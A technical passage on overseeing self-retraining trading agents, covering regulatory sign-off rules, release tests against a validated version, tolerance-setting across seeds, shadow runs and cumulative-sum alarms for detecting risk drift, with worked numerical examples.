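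Comparing output with outcomes works better for a forecast than for a trading policy. If a model predicts a 2 per cent gain and the stock gains 1 per cent, the error is one percentage point, and a bank can check whether the recalibrated model makes smaller errors. A trading position has no correct value to compare it with. The nearest outcome is profit, but Wang and Zhang's two TD3 agents earned almost the same return with betas 0.22 apart, so a bank would need to compare exposure as well.

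American regulators replaced their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve announced the new version in a letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and issued the text itself, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, jointly with two other banking agencies. The guidance treats recalibration as a possible remedy for a model that has started to perform badly, but has no provision for models that recalibrate themselves. The most relevant passage says that the timing and frequency of validation depend partly on how often and how much a model changes.

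The American text also has a weaker status, because a bank will not face supervisory criticism solely for departing from it. The agencies can still act if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The text is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance covers AI models other than generative and agentic ones. It therefore applies to a network that forecasts prices but not to a language model that trades. A reinforcement-learning agent that chooses its own trades is harder to classify because the guidance does not define "agentic". KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

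### Whether approval gives anyone a veto

RTS 6 appears to let a person block a substantial update, because someone must authorise it before the firm releases it. Whether that person can block each weekly retraining depends on what they sign. If each signature covers one set of parameters, they can reject any new set. But a firm could treat the retraining job as the algorithm and each new set of parameters as its normal output. The person would then sign once and never see the later versions. ESMA's decision to list retraining makes this approach harder to defend but does not clearly rule it out for small recalibrations.

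Whoever signs off on each version also needs enough information to judge it, which the written requests at Two Sigma apparently lacked. RTS 6 requires a review but does not specify that the reviewer must see the agent's exposure in calm and stressed markets.

The argument for signing off each retraining is that someone can refuse a riskier policy before it loses money. Sign-off also gives the firm a reason to produce the comparison the reviewer needs, and it records what a particular person accepted.

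Approving each retraining would take a moderate amount of staff time. A firm that retrains 40 agents weekly would need 2,080 approvals a year. At half an hour each, they would take 1,040 hours, a little over half of one person's working year. Waiting for approval also carries a risk, because the old policy keeps trading in the meantime and may be badly outdated when markets change quickly.

Routine approval is a more serious problem. If almost every retraining is harmless, a reviewer who has approved the last 200 has little reason to read the next report carefully. The signature then only looks like a check, and after a loss the reviewer may be blamed for a problem they had no realistic chance of noticing.

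A firm could reduce the number of human approvals by requiring them only when the new policy differs enough from the validated version. How well this works depends on how much training results vary by chance. Suppose the firm retrains from scratch, new data have no effect, and it flags any difference in beta above 0.1. If betas vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.03, about 2 per cent of retrainings would exceed the threshold on average, or roughly 40 a year across the 40 agents. With a standard deviation of 0.1, chance alone would flag nearly half, or about 1,000 a year, and the reviewer would again be approving retrainings as a matter of routine. The firm would first have to make training more stable, for example by averaging several agents.

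Officials have questioned whether human approval is the right safeguard. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, had suggested that for generative AI, retaining overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop. In June the Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, said that relying on a person to oversee every action an agent takes "is unlikely to be realistic", according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. At industry roundtables summarised by the Bank of England (2026), several participants said that the usual way of validating models, by understanding how inputs lead to outputs, could not continue in its current form as generative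 and agentic systems spread.

The FSB then began consulting in June on 12 "sound practices" for senior managers, according to Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026).

Breeden's objection is much stronger for trades than for retraining. The agent in the table sends 1,000 orders in a five-day week, too many for anyone to consider each one properly, while weekly retraining produces only one new policy. If an agent updates itself after every trade, however, it produces as many policies as trades, and the firm would have to freeze a version from time to time for someone to approve.

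Overall accountability can't replace a veto, because it determines who must answer for a loss without giving anyone the chance to prevent it. It can, however, give a senior manager a reason to insist on better release procedures. For example, the retraining job could keep the old policy running unless the new one passes a test of its exposure in both calm and stressed markets. A person would then have to decide only when a new policy fails, and if that person did nothing, the riskier policy would not be deployed.

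## Testing a retrained agent against the validated version before release

Before a retrained agent trades with real money, a firm can run it and the validated version on the same stored market situations and compare the positions they choose. The procedure below combines elements of software testing, medical-device regulation and research on reinforcement learning. It is not an established standard, and no published study appears to have tried the full procedure on a trading agent. EU supervisors list retraining among the changes that may call for new tests, but they don't specify a method.

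### Building the set of situations

A stored situation must contain everything the agent observes, including its cash and holdings. A single day is enough to compare two choices, but the firm needs stretches of several weeks to compare trading costs or how a position builds up, with both versions starting from the same portfolio. *FORESIGHT-9* (2026) replays trading policies in this way. It freezes each policy's code and settings, starts every policy with no holdings and capital of 1,000,000, and runs it over past data. It does this to check whether a ranking on past data still holds later, not to approve a release.

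The test set should include ordinary periods, past crises and invented stress cases. *SciPhy Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization* (2026) suggests inventing a crash by scaling up the falls in a historical one. The firm then has to recalculate moving averages and other indicators from the altered prices, or the agent will receive a combination of prices and indicators that could not occur in a real market. Invented cases matter because both versions may have trained on the real crises and learned to handle those particular days.

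*Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most methods for testing learned policies produce cases tailored to one policy. Its own method uses several policies to select cases by difficulty. A trading firm could adapt this by training agents from different seeds and building a test set from the situations where they disagree most, since the training data constrain the policy least there. The firm should also hide part of the set from the people who train the agent, so that they can't tune the agent to the test. When a new crisis occurs, the firm can add it to the set and run both the validated and retrained versions on it.

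### One release test

In a hypothetical example, an agent puts none, half or all of its money in an index fund, and the firm has stored 1,000 days of market data. The index moves 1 per cent on calm days and 3 per cent on volatile days, up as often as down in both cases. It falls 6 per cent on crash days.

| Type of day | Days | Choices that changed | Exposure, validated version | Exposure, candidate |
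|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 800 | 5% | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Volatile | 150 | 20% | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Crash | 50 | 60% | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| All | 1,000 | 10% | 0.755 | 0.80 |

The simplest measure is the share of changed actions:

$$C=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[a'(s_i)\neq a(s_i)\right]$$

Here a and a′ are the actions that the validated version and the candidate choose in situation s, and the bracket equals 1 if they differ. The candidate changed 100 of 1,000 choices, so C is 10 per cent. For an agent that always takes its top-rated action, C is the measure of churn that Schaul and colleagues used. C ignores the direction and size of a change, so it treats the 20 calm-day choices that rose by half the portfolio, the 20 that fell by half, and the 30 crash-day choices that went from nothing to fully invested as equal. If positions are on a continuous scale, almost every position will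 differ slightly, so the firm has to count only changes above some minimum size.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the probabilities behind the choices:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi')=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi'(a\mid s)}$$

Suppose that in some crash the validated version stays out with probability 0.9 and invests with probability 0.1, while the candidate's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. C would be zero because the most probable action hasn't changed, although the candidate is four times as likely to invest. But the divergence ignores how much is invested, so it would still be 0.23 if "invest" meant one per cent of the portfolio. It is also infinite if the candidate never takes an action that the validated version sometimes takes, so it is useless for agents that don't randomise.

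The difference in exposure, worked out separately for each type of situation k, is closer to what a risk manager needs:

$$\Delta_k=\frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{s\in k}\left[x'(s)-x(s)\right]$$

The average change in position is 0 on calm days, 0.10 on volatile days and 0.60 in crashes. Over all days it is only 0.045, which obscures the large change in crashes, so the firm has to set a tolerance for each type of day. Even within a type, opposite changes of the same size cancel, as they do on the calm days here. For an agent that chooses among stocks, the firm should also weight each position by the stock's beta, or the average will not show a switch into riskier shares.

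Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst cases. With losses L sorted from the largest down, the figure for the worst 5 per cent of 1,000 days is

$$\mathrm{ES}_{5\%}=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}L_{(i)}$$

The validated version's 50 worst days are ten crash days, on which it loses 3 per cent, and 40 volatile days, on which it loses 1.5 per cent, so its average loss is 1.8 per cent. On its 50 worst days, the candidate loses 6 per cent on 30 days, 3 per cent on ten and 1.5 per cent on ten, an average of 4.5 per cent. Its expected shortfall is therefore two and a half times as high, although its average exposure rose by only 6 per cent. Both figures depend on how many crash days the firm chose to store, so neither is a forecast. Expected shortfall also treats each day separately and misses losses that build up over weeks, so the firm should compare maximum drawdown on the longer stretches.

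Turnover, the share of the portfolio traded each day, can change while the holdings stay almost the same. Lin and colleagues ran eight agents that imitated a simple trading rule, then ran them again without further training but with the random noise that PPO adds during training. The noise lowered the agents' median overlap with the rule's 15 stocks only from 13.68 to 13.18, but it raised daily turnover from 21.5% to 49.9% of the portfolio. Small random shifts probably kept pushing stocks in and out of the top 15. A firm should therefore test an agent with the noise setting it will use in live trading.

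### Setting the tolerance

To learn how much difference chance alone produces, the firm repeatedly retrains the agent on the validated version's own data, using a different seed each time. It runs each retrained agent through the test and records how far it differs from the validated version. With 19 such agents, the firm can use the largest difference as its tolerance and expect false alarms in 5 per cent of tests, because a candidate trained on new data that had no effect would differ more than all 19 one time in 20.

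That rate applies to one measure in one type of situation. Four measures in three types of situation make 12 comparisons, and if these were independent, at least one would give a false alarm in 46 per cent of tests. To avoid this, the firm can divide each difference by the usual spread for that comparison, find the largest scaled difference for each of the 19 agents, and compare the candidate's largest with those.

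A firm that fine-tunes should repeat the fine-tuning step rather than the whole training. In either case, the tolerance should be based more on positions than on results. In *AI Trading's Alpha Singularity*, the Sharpe ratios of the PPO-based system had a standard deviation of 2.20 across three seeds, so almost any retrained agent would pass a test with a tolerance based on them.

Fixing the seed doesn't remove the need for these runs. *GzDRL* (2026), a system for training simulated robots, produced identical parameters in five runs with one seed, but its final scores varied by about 7 per cent across seeds. Lin and colleagues say they could also make their runs repeatable by fixing the order of the calculations, though this would slow them down. But new data change the early updates, and small differences can grow from there, so two runs with the same seed and different data still differ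 partly by chance.

Tests of language-model traders must also allow for variation between runs, because the same version can answer differently each time. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of robot arms, separates this variation from differences between training seeds by testing the same trained policy twice and also testing policies from different seeds. *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-agent Systems* (2025) gives an agent the same set of queries on two dates and compares the change with the differences between repeated runs. A firm could use stored market situations as the queries.

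Repeated runs can be expensive. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, calculates that detecting a ten-point drop in a language-model agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and a 10 per cent chance of missing a real drop. For 50 scenarios at 5 to 15 dollars a run, one check would cost 25,000 to 75,000 dollars. Storing the old version's runs halves the work in later checks. Bhardwaj also adds "inconclusive" to the usual verdicts of pass and fail, which suits a release test because the firm can keep the old version running while it collects more evidence. The number of runs needed rises steeply as the change to be detected gets smaller. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that detecting a two-point improvement 80 per cent of the time takes about nine runs per agent, while a one-point improvement takes 36.

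An increase in risk can be too large even if it is within the chance variation between seeds. If agents trained on the old data have crash exposures from 0.1 to 0.7, a candidate at 0.7 is within the normal range, but it would lose seven times as much in a crash as a validated version at 0.1. So a person also has to set a ceiling on the increase in risk, whatever its cause.

Suppose the ceiling on beta is 0.05 above the validated version's beta, and betas vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.03. About 12 per cent of candidates would then exceed the ceiling by chance. These results would be false alarms about the effect of the new data, but correct warnings about risk, because the candidates really do have higher betas. If both versions were averages of nine agents, a candidate would exceed the ceiling by chance only about once in 5,000 tests.

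When a candidate fails, a firm may reasonably retrain once with another seed. But a firm that keeps retraining until a candidate passes is selecting agents that happen to look good on the stored days, so it should run its final choice on the hidden part of the set.

### When small changes add up

Suppose a firm retrains every month, each retraining raises beta by 0.03, and the tolerance is 0.05.

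| Version | Beta | Change from predecessor | Change from validated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validated | 0.80 | – | – |
| Month 1 | 0.83 | 0.03, passes | 0.03, passes |
| Month 2 | 0.86 | 0.03, passes | 0.06, fails |
| Month 12 | 1.16 | 0.03, passes | 0.36, fails |

If the firm compares each version with its predecessor, all 12 pass and beta ends 0.36 higher. The portfolio would then lose 23.2 per cent on average when the index falls 20 per cent, instead of 16 per cent. If the firm compares each version with the validated one, the second retraining fails and the firm keeps using the month 1 version.

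Medical statisticians call this kind of gradual decline bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated automatic approval rules for diagnostic software. The rules tested each new version's sensitivity (the share of ill patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), and allowed either to be up to five percentage points worse if the other improved. In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the two measures switching each time. In another, the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better.

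The table gives averages over 50 repetitions. A bad approval is the approval of a version that falls short of any earlier approved one, and the table gives the maximum number that occurred, on average, in a window of 15 time steps.

| New version compared with | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Steady decline: bad approvals | Ups and downs: final sensitivity | Ups and downs: bad approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
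| Latest approved version | 71.5% | 1.18 | 80.1% | 0.02 |
| Original version | 77.9% | 0.06 | 74.9% | 6.30 |
| Every approved version | 77.8% | 0 | 79.9% | 0 |
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% | 0 |

Comparing each version with the original prevented the creep but worked poorly when quality rose and fell. Once the software had become much better than the original, a version could lose most of that gain and still pass. A trading firm would have the same problem if its tolerance covered only increases in risk. Suppose retraining had lowered the live agent's beta from the validated version's 0.80 to 0.50. A candidate at 0.84 would pass against the validated version, although it would raise the live agent's beta by 0.34. The firm can prevent this by applying the tolerance in both directions, or by also comparing each candidate with the live version.

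Comparing with every approved version was the safest rule, but it delayed improvements. When every proposal was a real gain of four points, average sensitivity over the simulation was 75.3 per cent under this rule, 77.1 per cent when comparing with only the latest version, and 79.0 per cent when approving everything.

Feng and colleagues' safest rule also failed when the relative performance of versions kept changing, as it may in markets. Final sensitivity was 63.3 per cent, compared with 77.3 per cent with no updates. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), is therefore aimed at keeping the total error over time low instead of controlling each approval. The exposure test largely avoids this problem because a frozen policy takes the same position on a stored day whenever the firm runs the test, whereas a version's accuracy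 depends on the current patients.

Release tests in other fields often compare a new version with the one it replaces. *BetaMem* (2026), a system that revises its own rules for what a robot should remember, replays the active rules and each candidate on the same cases and rejects candidates outside a tolerance. It then tries the best candidate in a limited trial and keeps the information needed to restore the previous rules. Because each candidate is compared only with the active version, small losses within the tolerance could add up over successive updates.

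The firm will need a new reference when the validated version eventually becomes outdated. But if it validates a new one every month, it is again comparing each version with its predecessor. Feng and colleagues suggest a full analysis by human experts every couple of years, with automatic rules in between. For a trading agent, the people who approve a new reference should also see how far the agent's exposure has moved since the first reference.

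### Estimating profit from recorded trades

A candidate can pass the exposure test and still be a worse trader. Off-policy evaluation estimates what a new policy would earn from the records of an old one. The basic method gives more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would take more often:

$$\hat V(\pi')=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi'(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}\,r_i$$

Here r is the reward that followed action a in situation s. Suppose a market maker's validated version posted narrow quotes 80 per cent of the time, earning an average of 10 dollars per quote, and wide quotes 20 per cent of the time, earning an average of 20 dollars. The candidate would post each half the time. The estimate therefore weights each recorded narrow quote by 0.625 and each wide one by 2.5, giving 15 dollars per quote for the candidate, compared with 12 for the validated version.

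A market maker needs this method because it sees results only for the quotes it posted. An agent that only decides how much of an index to hold, and is too small to move prices, doesn't need it, because past prices already show what any position would have earned. The method also requires that the old policy sometimes tried each action, so an agent that always takes its top-rated action leaves no data on the other actions to reweight. The weights multiply over a sequence of decisions, so a run of 20 wide quotes would count about 90 million times. In 2011 Dudík, Langford and Li proposed a "doubly robust" estimate, which predicts the reward with a model and uses the weights only to correct the model's errors.

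Safe policy improvement turns such estimates into a rule for release. In a version that Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh introduced in 2015, the new policy replaces the old one only if a statistical test shows that it is better:

$$\hat V(\pi')-\hat V(\pi)-z\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}>0$$

With z at 1.645, a policy that is no better passes at most about 5 per cent of the time. Suppose a candidate appears to earn 0.02 per cent a day more than the old version, and the daily difference has a standard deviation σ of 0.5 per cent. The candidate would need about 1,700 trading days of data, or almost seven years, to pass this test, so few monthly retrainings would pass. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) defines the problem with an admissible loss, which is more practical for a firm that only wants evidence that the candidate isn't much worse.

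In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025) identify the decisions on which several nearly equally good policies disagree, leave those to the old policy, and then apply the test. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, they released a policy worse than the old one at most 5 per cent of the time. With 1,000 or more observations, their method improved on the old policy more often than the alternatives did, but a simpler method did better with 500 or fewer. The simulations involved single yes-or-no decisions, which are much easier than a sequence of trades.

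Another approach keeps the old policy's action wherever the data contain too few examples to justify a change. Laroche, Trichelair and des Combes proposed it in 2019, and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on it. It suits trading well, because an agent retrained on a quiet year would keep the validated version's behaviour in crashes. The firm would have to group similar market situations, since exact ones never recur, and the formal guarantee requires a lot of data for each combination of situation and action. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends the theory to deep networks that keep learning. Its method keeps each update close to the current policy but doesn't limit how far the policy can move from a validated one over many updates.

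All these guarantees concern average reward. If the reward is profit alone, the candidate in the worked example could pass after a rising market despite its losses in crashes. The guarantees can therefore supplement the exposure test but not replace it.

### The agent's own effect on prices

Stored prices don't react to the agent's orders. In a real market, a large order uses up the best offers and other traders respond to it, so *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) uses simulated traders. The problem grows with the size of the orders. In *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026), a study of stock-index futures, assuming no reaction was reasonable when the algorithm made up 4.5 per cent of trading volume but harder to justify at 6.9 per cent.

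How often orders exceed all the visible offers in a replay also depends on the market. In *Does a Trading Policy Need to Know What It Trades?* (2026), this happened in only 2 of 45,444 replayed episodes on Nasdaq. On IEX, a smaller exchange, it happened in about 10 per cent of episodes for stocks with wide gaps between buying and selling prices.

A firm can add an estimated price effect to the replay. Abbade and Costa (2026), in *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, give the widely used square-root law:

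$$I=Y\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{Q}{V}}$$

I is the expected price change, σ the stock's daily volatility, Q the size of the order, V the average daily volume, and Y a constant usually between 0.5 and 1. With Y at 1, selling 1 per cent of the daily volume on a day with 2 per cent volatility moves the price by 0.2 per cent. Selling 4 per cent in a crash with 5 per cent volatility moves the price by 1 per cent. A replay without this correction therefore understates losses most in the crisis cases.

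*RL-Exec* (2025) replays Bitcoin order books, charges the agent for its effect on prices, and runs the comparison strategies at the same moments under the same cost model. If a firm tests the validated and retrained versions this way, errors in the cost model partly cancel in the comparison, provided the two versions trade similar amounts.

The cost model used in training can change an agent's risk. Abbade and Costa trained agents on Nasdaq-100 stocks with either a flat fee or a charge that grows with order size. PPO's maximum drawdown was 20 per cent with the flat fee and 16 per cent with the size-based charge. TD3 with default settings traded 19 per cent of its portfolio a day with the flat fee and 1 per cent with the size-based charge. They appear to have run each combination once, so chance may explain some of the differences. Still, making the simulator more realistic is likely to change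 how the next retrained agent trades.

### How often such tests catch a change

No published study appears to give detection rates for a release test of trading agents. The closest figures come from tests of language-model agents. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) compared runs of the same agent with different seeds, so any difference between runs had to be noise. When one seed controlled a whole run, the results varied 1.7 times as much as a standard formula predicted, so a test based on that formula would raise too many false alarms.

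The study then added artificial changes of known size to the results. For one agent, a test that used six runs on each side detected a three-point change every time and a two-point change 74.5 per cent of the time. A common test that used one run on each side detected the three-point change 29.5 per cent of the time and the two-point change 12.8 per cent of the time. A stricter test, with a stronger guarantee against false attribution, missed artificial changes of up to ten points.

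A test can detect more changes in behaviour if it records what the agent did, not just whether it passed. Bhardwaj found that comparing a summary of each run, including which tools the agent used and how many steps it took, detected 86 per cent of changes in behaviour, while comparing only passes and failures detected none. The equivalent in trading is to record the agent's positions as well as its profit.

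A trading firm can measure its test's detection rate using the agents it trained to set the tolerance. For example, it adds 0.1 to each agent's exposure on crash days, runs the test, and counts how many agents the test flags, then repeats with 0.2 and 0.3. It should also plant changes that appear only in a kind of crash missing from the stored set, all of which the test will miss no matter how many seeds the firm has used.

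## Detecting a change in risk-taking while the agent trades

A release test covers only the market situations a firm has stored, and an agent that updates itself between trades may never go through one. The firm therefore also has to monitor the live agent. Comparing the agent's positions with those the validated version would have taken can reveal a change in risk within days, whereas profits and losses can take most of a year to do so.

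### How long returns take to reveal a higher beta

When a firm estimates beta from n days of returns, the standard error of the estimate is roughly

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\beta)\approx\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon}{\sigma_m\sqrt{n}}$$

Here σ_m is the index's daily volatility, and σ_ε is the residual volatility, the size of the portfolio's daily moves that the index does not explain. If both are 1 per cent, the standard error after 25 days is 0.2. A rise of 0.2 in beta, about the gap between Wang and Zhang's two TD3 agents, would be no larger than the standard error.

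Suppose the firm knows the old beta exactly and tests at the 5 per cent level, which means that an unchanged agent fails one test in 20. To catch the rise four times out of five (80 per cent power), the firm needs

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{0.2}\right)^2\approx 196$$

trading days, or more than nine months. A firm that retrains weekly would have released about 39 policies by then, and the estimate would be an average across all of them.

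The time needed to detect a change depends on the assumptions. If the firm must also estimate the old beta, it needs about 392 days of data before the change and 392 after it. Testing only for increases cuts the 196 days to about 155. If the index moves 2 per cent a day and the residual volatility stays at 1 per cent, 49 days are enough, but extra beta also costs the most on such days. Hourly returns, with seven readings a day, could shorten the wait to about 28 days if the firm can price everything in the portfolio each hour.

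Average profit takes far longer than beta to reveal a change in risk-taking. If the market returns 8 per cent a year, an extra 0.2 of beta adds 1.6 percentage points to the expected annual return. A portfolio with a beta of about 1 and the volatilities above has an annual volatility of about 22 per cent, so detecting the extra profit with the same power would take about 1,500 years.

### Running the validated version in the shadow

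In a shadow run, the validated version receives the same live data as the agent and chooses positions, but sends no orders. Each day the firm subtracts the validated version's exposure from the agent's. The firm can calculate this exposure gap without estimating beta, because it reads both positions directly. In the earlier example, where the agent's holding doubled in a volatile week, a shadow run would have shown the risk manager how much the old policy would have held.

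Engineers more often put the new policy in the shadow and leave the old one in control. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this for policies that manage communications networks, and scores each decision by

$$\text{risk score}=\hat C(s,a')-\hat C(s,a)$$

where Ĉ predicts the cost of an action in situation s, a′ is the action that the learned policy proposes, and a is the one that the controller in charge takes. A trading firm could use the predicted loss if the index fell 5 per cent. With an exposure of 0.8 for the new policy and 0.4 for the old one, the predicted losses are 4 and 2 per cent of the portfolio, so the score is 2 percentage points. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises continuing until the score is stable across different kinds of traffic and equipment failures. For a trading agent, that would mean waiting for volatile markets, which may not come for months.

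A shadow run can catch problems that tests before release miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to the software of embodied agents, such as robots, first in an isolated sandbox and then in shadow mode. The sandbox caught 24 cases per seed of what the paper calls policy-related drift, and shadow mode caught another 17. The sandbox missed all eight cases of unstable retrying that shadow mode found, because that fault appeared only with live timing.

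British guidance for banks, SS1/23, already suggests running models in parallel as one form of monitoring, in a passage quoted by the blog Burning Cost (2026). Running the validated version beside the agent would also let a bank see directly the combined effect of small recalibrations. The PRA wants banks to assess that effect over a long enough period, according to KPMG (2023).

However, the gap becomes harder to interpret as the two portfolios drift apart. Suppose the agent and the validated version differ by 0.01 in what they buy each day, in a random direction, and nothing pulls their holdings back together. After 250 days the gap will typically be about 0.16, even though neither tends to take more risk. The firm can avoid this by giving the validated version the agent's actual holdings every morning and comparing only that day's choice. But if the agent consistently buys 0.01 more, the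 daily comparison will keep showing a gap of 0.01, while after 20 days the agent's exposure will be 0.20 higher than the validated version's would have been on its own. It makes sense to run both kinds of shadow, so that the firm can measure both the daily difference in choices and its cumulative effect on exposure.

A shadow agent's orders never reach the market, so the firm must also assume what prices they would have filled at. This assumption is least reliable for a market maker, which sees results only for the quotes it posts.

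The reference version also becomes outdated. If the firm validated it two years ago, it may now face conditions that were absent from its training, where its choices are unreliable. The gap then measures how much the two policies differ, but the firm cannot tell from it which one is wrong. If the policies differ only in crashes, the gap will stay at zero until a crash occurs, so a shadow run cannot replace the test on stored crises.

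### A cumulative-sum alarm

A daily exposure gap is noisy. An alarm that reacts only to large gaps will miss a small, lasting one, and an alarm that reacts to small gaps will go off constantly. The cumulative-sum alarm, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence over several days. It belongs to statistical process control, the branch of statistics that factories use to notice when a machine has slipped out of adjustment. For increases in exposure, it is

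$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+z_t-k),\qquad \text{alarm when } S_t>h$$

Here z is the day's gap divided by its normal spread. Subtracting the allowance k every day keeps small random gaps from building up. The sum never falls below zero, so a long quiet period does not delay a later alarm.

Suppose the gap normally averages zero with a spread of 0.05, and k is 0.5 and h is 4. After the second day, an update makes the agent take more risk.

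| Day | Exposure gap | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.03 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 0.07 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 1.4 | 4.6, alarm |

No single gap reached two spreads, a common threshold for a one-day warning, but the sum passed 4 on the sixth day after the update.

The value of k determines which changes the alarm catches fastest. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends half the size of the shift that one wants to detect, so 0.5 suits a shift of one spread. The value of h determines the trade-off between delay and false alarms. SAS Institute's *XCHART Statement* (1999), a manual page for statistical software, gives the average number of readings before an alarm. With one reading a day and k at 0.5, the figures are:

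| h | Days to a false alarm | Days to catch a shift of half a spread | Days to catch a shift of one spread | Days to catch a shift of two spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 17.4 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 335 | 26.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 931 | 38.0 | 10.4 | 4.0 |

Raising h from 3 to 5 cuts the false alarm rate to about an eighth and delays detection of a one-spread shift by four days. A firm with 40 agents would get a false alarm about every eight trading days with h at 4, and about every 23 with h at 5. Adding a second sum to detect falls in exposure doubles the false alarm rate.

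If the agent only decides how much of an index fund to hold, its exposure is its beta. Assuming a normal spread of 0.05, a lasting rise of 0.2 is four times the spread, and the alarm with h at 4 catches it in about two days on average, compared with 196 days when using returns. The comparison favours the shadow run because it assumes that spread and a gap that is present every day.

A gap that appears only in volatile markets can go undetected. Suppose one day in ten is volatile, the gap is 0.2 on those days and zero otherwise, and there is no other noise. Each volatile day adds 3.5 to the sum, which is not enough for an alarm, and the next nine calm days bring the sum back to zero, so the alarm never goes off. The firm can solve this by keeping a separate sum for each type of market and updating it only on days of that type. The sum for volatile markets would then reach 7 on the second volatile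 day.

The SAS figures assume that readings are independent. Exposure gaps often aren't, because an agent that holds too much today will probably hold too much tomorrow, and this makes false alarms more frequent than the table shows. The daily comparison resets holdings each morning, so its gaps should be less affected. A firm can check the false alarm rate by running the alarm on agents retrained on the old data with different seeds, the same group it uses to set the tolerance for a release test.

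Investors already use CUSUM to monitor fund managers. In a 2003 study summarised by IBM Research, Philips, Yashchin and Stein show that a CUSUM can detect performance no better than the benchmark in 40 months, compared with the 40 years commonly claimed to be needed to determine whether a fund beats its benchmark. They also prove that no other procedure detects underperformance faster for the same rate of false alarms. Morgan Stanley's *When Good Managers Stumble* (2025) describes a version that adds a comparison with similar funds. These methods monitor returns, so they still take years to raise an alarm. A shadow run is faster mainly because it uses positions instead of returns.

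A firm that cannot run a shadow, perhaps because a provider has withdrawn the old language model, could apply a similar alarm to beta. *Page's Sequential Procedure for Change-Point Detection in Time Series Regression* (2013) simulates alarms for changes in a fitted line. After 1,000 readings of history, one version took a median of 75 readings to detect a change at the start of monitoring, and 376 to detect a change 5,000 readings later. The firm may therefore need to restart the alarm occasionally, though restarting it causes more false alarms.

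### FineFT and markets the agent does not know

Some trading systems monitor the market for conditions in which the agent's policy may be unreliable. *FineFT* (Qin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes one for cryptocurrency futures, which are contracts to trade a coin later at a price fixed now. It trades with five-fold leverage, so a 1 per cent move in the price can change the trader's capital by 5 per cent. It observes about 300 technical indicators and its own position, and its reward is the change in the value of its account.

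In the first of three stages, the researchers train a group of DQN agents. They all first learn from the same examples, including some from a program that uses future prices to compute the best trades. After that, each new experience goes mainly to the agent that already predicts its value best and to that agent's neighbours in a fixed numbering. An agent that does well in price surges therefore gets more surges to learn from, and the agents become specialists.

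In the second stage, the researchers divide a later period of prices into five market types by trend, from bear to bull, and keep the most profitable agent for each. They also train a variational autoencoder for each type, a network that compresses the indicators into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct them. The network reconstructs combinations of indicators well only when they resemble those in its training data.

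In live use, the system converts each network's error into a rank among the errors from its own market type, so a score of 0.3 means that the current market fits that type better than 30 per cent of the original examples did. It combines recent scores, giving more weight to the latest, and picks the agent whose market type fits best. If even the best score is below a threshold, a conservative policy takes over. This policy never opens a position, and it holds any existing one until the trade has fallen more than 5 per cent from its peak, then closes it.

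Qin and colleagues trained the system on prices from 2022, used the first half of 2023 to choose the agents and settings, and tested it on the second half. They compared it with 12 other methods. The table shows its results next to those of whichever of those methods earned the most in each market.

| Coin | FineFT return | FineFT maximum drawdown | Most profitable alternative, return | Most profitable alternative, maximum drawdown |
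|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNB | 83.7% | 15.5% | 86.7% | 34.9% |
| Bitcoin | 76.9% | 23.5% | 33.4% | 42.6% |
| Polkadot | 18.4% | 21.9% | 220.4% | 32.4% |
| Ether | 39.1% | 17.0% | 48.7% | 48.3% |

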